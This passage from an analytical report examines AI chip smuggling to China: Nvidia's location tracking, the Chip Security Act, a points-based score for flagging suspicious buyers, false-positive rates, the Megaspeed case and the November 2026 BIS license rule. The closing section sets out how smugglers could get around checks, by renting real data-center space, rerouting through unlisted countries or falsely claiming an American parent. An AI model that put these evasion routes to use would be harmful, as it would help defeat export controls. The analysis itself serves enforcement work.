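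On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. The $2.5 billion of servers that Company-1 allegedly bought would hold about 71,000 GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorized sites. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

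The proposed Chip Security Act could extend such checks beyond Nvidia's cloud customers. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the law passed to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that location signals are one of several options, and that the department could choose periodic inspections instead. Rehman objects that periodic inspections need not be random, so a company could prepare for them, as Company-1 allegedly did before the Commerce inspection.

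The bill also lists a statement from the company as an option, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If the department accepted only that, it would add little to the score, since English allegedly signed two false certificates without difficulty.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could implement them. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds also weakens the industry group's objection, at least for recent chips. The bill is not yet law, but on 3 December 2026 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*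 (Faisal, 2026).

### Which cases an alert would have changed

Suppose a verified report from the wrong country scores six points and two months of silence after delivery scores three. Silence scores lower because some lawful buyers' data centers open late. For the same reason, it is grouped with data center space and order size, and only the highest of the three scores counts. The table assumes that today's software had been installed or required at the time, and uses the minimum scores.

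| Scheme | Did the software cover the earlier chips? | Seller's score before last shipment | After silence | After a report from the wrong country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxuriate Your Life | Not public | 0 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Aperia | At least some | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| ALX | Yes | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Earthmade | Not public | 0 | 3, if covered | 6, if covered |
| Janford | No | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Hao Global | Yes | 6 | 7 | 12 |
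| English's orders | Nothing shipped | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Company-1 | Yes | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Flying Tiger | Yes | 4 | 4 | 10 |

A report from China would have greatly changed most of these scores, but smugglers would have little reason to run the software there, so silence is more likely. Silence appears to add nothing to the scores for Company-1 and Flying Tiger only because those scores are based on the assumption that someone had already discovered the missing data center space. If the sellers had believed the false leases and the inspection report, silence would have raised both scores from zero to three.

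Server reports would have had the most time to matter in the Company-1 case. Servers from the spring of 2024 would have sent no reports for about ten months before the surge of April and May 2025, and non-working replicas could not have sent reports in their place. For Flying Tiger, reports from the first two servers could have replaced a visit before the second delivery.

Missing reports are also useful without any score. If a contract requires a customer's servers to report, Nvidia can stop the next order just because they haven't, and leave the customer to explain why.

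Aperia is the kind of customer that Nvidia's new requirement covers, and the other signals reveal little about it. But the alert would have shown where the servers were, not who owned them, so everything would have looked normal if Aperia's alleged buyers ran them at the address Aperia had declared. Hao Global might have avoided the requirement on its first order by claiming an American end user.

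The software could not have covered Janford's A100s. Avellar and Grunewald suggest another check that doesn't depend on the chip model, in which the seller asks an end user at short notice to send back particular chips. They rate this as highly effective too, since a buyer who had already sold the chips to China would struggle to return them. But the request would also interrupt work at an honest data center, so a seller would probably want some other reason for suspicion before asking.

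## How lawful buyers would score

Hao Global's thirteen points would mean little if ordinary customers often scored thirteen too. Nobody publishes the file of a customer who did nothing wrong, so any comparison has to use invented buyers. Each of the three below has features that are common in lawful trade.

### Three buyers with nothing to hide

One is a cloud company that registered in Johor, Malaysia, eight months ago and is now ordering 64 H200 servers for about $18 million. Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), so a young company with a large order isn't unusual there. The company's building won't have enough power until three months after the servers arrive. A logistics company imports the servers and is listed on the papers as the final consignee. The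 main shareholder, a property group in Kuala Lumpur, pays the deposit.

Another is a Californian reseller that has been in business for eleven years and is supplying a Malaysian university with four servers. A research foundation is paying the price of about $1.1 million. The server maker phones the university's purchasing office, which has never heard of the order because a laboratory placed it with grant money.

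The last buyer is the Singapore office of an American cloud company. It pays for 500 servers that a German subsidiary will run in Frankfurt. A hurried reviewer compares the order with the billing address and finds a small office with no data center.

The table scores them before and after someone asks the obvious question.

| Buyer | Seller | Bank | Government | Pooled | Pooled, after one more check |
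|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian cloud company | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Reseller supplying a university | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Singapore office | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

The cloud company would score nine points, more than ALX, which had eight before its last shipment. Only Hao Global and Janford would score higher. Once the data center's developer confirms the reserved power and the connection date, the cloud company's score falls to five, which still ties it with Earthmade. The university's score falls when the laboratory confirms the order, and the Singapore office's score falls when the reviewer looks at Frankfurt instead.

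This comparison probably understates the gap between the charged companies and the invented buyers, because the charged companies' points are minimums based on partial records, while the invented buyers' files are complete. But a seller's records are partial too, and the honest cloud company would look worse than most of the charged companies until someone called the data center.

### How common a different payer is

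Nvidia's statements give some idea of how often lawful buyers pay from one country for servers in another. Singapore made up 22% of the company's billed revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2025 because customers had centralized their invoicing there, finance chief Colette Kress told investors in NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Earlier that year, a spokesperson said that many customers use Singapore entities to buy products going to "the US and the West" (The Star, 2025).

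If 22% of lawful buyers have a payer in a different country from the servers, the signal's likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.22, or about 4.5, even if every diverter does the same. If only half of diverters do, the ratio is about 2.3. The score gives two points for a different payer, which means a ratio of 4, so one point may be more accurate. However, the 22% is a share of revenue rather than of buyers, and a few huge customers could account for most of it.

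Kress also said that over 99% of the data center computing revenue billed to Singapore was for customers based in the United States. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA’s Singapore Revenue Hits Record High, Now Second to the U.S*, takes this to rule out chips going from Singapore to China. That is too strong, for two reasons:

- Nvidia billed about $10.3 billion to Singapore that quarter, so the remaining 1% could be up to about $100 million. At Earthmade's price, that would buy more than 350 servers.
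- If Nvidia counts Dell and Super Micro as US-based customers here, the 99% could include chips that a company like Aperia later bought from them.

The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025) says the small share of Nvidia's products physically delivered to Singapore went mainly to large enterprises and the government. Outsiders can no longer track the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore, because Nvidia now reports revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters. The table in NVIDIA's *Segment Information* has no line for Singapore.

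### Why most alerts would be wrong

Suppose a seller has 5,000 buyers and 25 of them are diverters, the same 1 in 200 as before. Its threshold catches 20 of the diverters and also flags 3% of the 4,975 lawful buyers, which is about 149. Of the seller's 169 alerts, 20 (12%) are correct.

That is much better than choosing buyers at random, which would be right 0.5% of the time. But it depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows. The next table varies only the base rate.

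| Diverters among 5,000 buyers | Diverters caught | Lawful buyers flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 150 | 3% |
| 25 | 20 | 149 | 12% |
| 250 | 200 | 143 | 58% |

Assuming that 80% of diverters would be caught is also optimistic. With the pooled minimum scores, a threshold of four points would flag seven of the nine schemes by the day before their last shipment (in English's case, the day before the second attempt). On the earlier date, it would flag only three. If a third of the 25 diverters were caught (about eight), only 5% of the alerts would be correct. Even seven out of nine overstates how well the scores would work, because the person who set the weights already knew the cases.

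The 3% is also invented. All three lawful buyers above would cross a four-point threshold before anyone asked them a question, and if many real customers resemble them, the true figure could be several times higher. It would make sense to ask the questions that take little effort before calculating the final score.

### What a reviewer would do with the list

A seller could work through the 169 buyers in stages, so that only the most doubtful get an expensive check. The figures in this example are also invented.

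| Check | Buyers checked | Staff time for each | Diverters still on the list | Lawful buyers still on the list | Share of the list that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the end user on an independently found number | 169 | 2 hours | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Confirm power and space with the data center | 67 | 8 hours | 15 | 9 | 63% |
| Visit the site and test any servers already delivered | 24 | 40 hours | Depends on the visit | Depends on the visit | Not estimated |

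This adds up to about 1,800 hours, roughly one employee's working year, which a company selling billions of dollars' worth of servers can afford. The score never flags five of the 25 diverters, and the checks wrongly clear another five before the visits, so the list would contain at most 15.

An alert that is right 12% of the time is reason enough to phone the buyer, since an honest buyer may barely notice the call. But 12% is far too low to justify refusing the sale, because the seller would turn away more than seven lawful buyers for every diverter.

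Holding a shipment is somewhere in between. At $2 per GPU per hour, a two-week delay to an order of 27 servers costs the buyer about $145,000 in lost rental income. Delaying seven or eight lawful buyers to stop one diverter would cost those buyers about $1.1 million in total, while the diverter's 27 servers would be worth about $7.6 million. The price of the servers is only a rough stand-in for the harm of them reaching China, but a government might well accept that tradeoff.

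A seller has less reason to question buyers, because honest customers may go to a competitor and diverters pay in full. Fines and bad publicity can change that, but only if the seller thinks someone will find out about the diversion.

### What charged cases leave out

Weights based on charged cases will tend to be too high for whatever signs got people caught. Suppose 20 of 100 diverters have names as odd as Janford's, and investigators catch half of those 20 and 5% of the other 80. They would then charge 14 companies, and ten of them, or 71%, would have odd names, although only 20% of all diverters do.

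If 2% of lawful buyers also have odd names, the likelihood ratio calculated from the charged cases is about 36, but the true ratio is 10. A score based on the charged cases would give an odd name about five points instead of a little over three. Reviewers would then look even harder at companies with odd names and catch more of them, while those with ordinary names would keep getting through.

Random checks are the best way to avoid this circularity, since they don't depend on what earlier investigators found suspicious. In the example with 5,000 buyers, five of the 4,831 unflagged buyers are diverters, so checking 50 at random would have only about a 5% chance of finding one. But if all 50 turned out to be honest, the seller could be about 95% confident that diverters made up less than 6% of the unflagged buyers. With 300 checks and the same result, that limit falls to about 1%.

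Nobody knows how much smuggling goes uncharged. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a Center for a New American Security report, that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

The nine schemes can be compared only roughly with the median estimate. If Company-1 bought its servers at an even pace and sent them all to China, it accounts for about 36,000 GPUs in 2024. The other schemes add perhaps 12,000, mostly from Earthmade and Aperia, although only a few of Aperia's servers have been traced to China. The total of about 48,000 is a third of the median estimate, or less than a tenth if Company-1 is excluded.

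One indictment changed how much of the smuggling the cases seem to cover, and another could change it again. If the allegations about Company-1 are right, the low end of the estimate is probably too low, since that one buyer would have accounted for more than three times that amount. If the high end is right, the cases leave most smuggling unexplained, including whatever methods have worked best.

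### Megaspeed, a buyer under investigation

Some large buyers are neither clearly lawful nor charged with anything. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that press reports connect with Li, became the largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia in less than three years. Crypto News Navigator, summarizing a Bloomberg investigation from December 2025, reports that Megaspeed imported billions of dollars' worth of chips, and that these imports do not appear to match the chips running in its known data centers. US investigators were looking into whether Megaspeed had moved chips to China without a license, or was really a Chinese company registered in Singapore.

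According to AllMind's *Singapore police probe Nvidia customer Megaspeed over alleged China export violations*, Megaspeed bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products through a Malaysian subsidiary. If all of that money went on servers at Earthmade's price, it would have bought about 7,100, which would need some 71 megawatts before cooling. If the servers are where they should be, Megaspeed should be able to account fairly easily for any servers that reporters couldn't locate. Some could be in storage or in data centers the reporters didn't know about, and Megaspeed could show delivery records and electricity bills.

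Nvidia defended its customer Megaspeed in 2025, saying Nvidia staff had visited the company's sites and seen a commercial cloud of a kind US rules allowed. A visit can confirm that a data center is real without accounting for every chip the company imported, so Nvidia and Bloomberg could both have accurately described what they saw.

Before November 2026, US export controls did not stop foreign data centers from renting computing power remotely to Chinese customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A buyer with Chinese customers could therefore have been lawful, but the chips would have needed a license if its parent company was Chinese.

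Megaspeed has not been charged with a crime, as far as is publicly known. The US blacklisted it in November 2026 through an administrative decision, and Singapore's police are still investigating what they called "suspected breaches of our domestic laws" (CryptoRank, *Nvidia client Megaspeed investigated in Singapore for export violations*, citing CNBC).

If Bloomberg's comparison is right, a seller would have given Megaspeed five points, four for the data centers and one for being new. The invented Malaysian cloud company also starts with five points, for the same two reasons. A seller couldn't tell the two apart by score, but probably could with a list of where each server is installed.

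### The license requirement of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule that affects both kinds of buyer. The rule, which took effect three days later, requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which BIS says have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Department can add other countries to the list.

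Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The invented cloud company and the reseller supplying the university would now need a license. The Singapore office would not, because its servers are going to Germany, and its American parent would exempt it even if they were going to Singapore. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19 could raise* (2026) notes that the exemption could give American cloud companies an advantage over other data center operators in Thailand.

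Singapore's government responded that it does not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws, and that it was going over the details with US authorities (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’ after the U.S. proposes*). The rule could still change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster notes that goods already in transit had a conditional 30-day grace period.

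The same rule limits remote access. It requires a license to send chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the sender knows the center will rent a large amount of computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s in 95 servers. Data centers that already rent out more than this have 90 days to get a license.

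Some Chinese companies may lose computing power they were renting lawfully, and a few may turn to smugglers instead. If the share of diverters among buyers doubled from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100, the odds that any given buyer is a diverter would roughly double, which is equivalent to adding a point to each score. Lawful sales of H200s to China could reduce the share of diverters.

### How smugglers could adapt

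The new rule will probably change what several of the signals are worth. The predictions below are guesses.

| Signal | Points now | Likely change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified end user | 3 | Up, if the buyer claims an American parent | A false claim now avoids a license application |
| New or inactive company | 1 | Up for American buyers | Straw buyers like Hao Global become more attractive |
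| Description mismatch | 4 | Up | More smugglers have a reason to hide that a box contains GPUs |
| Repeated route | 0 | Up for unfamiliar routes | Smugglers may move to countries that still need no license |
| China or Hong Kong money | 2 | Down | Careful smugglers will send it through more intermediaries |
| No matching data center | 4 | Up at first, then down | Smugglers can rent real space |

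Unlicensed shipments to the five countries are now easy to check for. A computer can compare each export filing with BIS's licenses and its list of exempt American buyers, and a person can review the filings that match neither. This check would have caught Earthmade's shipment to Kuala Lumpur if the rule had applied in 2024, unless Earthmade had obtained a license with false papers or claimed an American end user.

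The route is the easiest thing for a smuggler to change. Flying Tiger's servers allegedly went through Japan, which is not among the five countries. A sudden rise in orders from a country with few data centers would be worth investigating, but smuggled orders would be harder to spot in a country like Japan, which has plenty of lawful demand.

The data center check is only slightly harder to beat. At $150 per kilowatt per month, a plausible price for space in a large data center, the power for 64 servers costs about $96,000 a month. That is a small expense for someone reselling $18 million of servers at a large markup. The data center would then truthfully confirm the contract, and the buyer would avoid the four points the score adds for a missing data center. To catch this, a seller would have to ask whether the servers were drawing any power.
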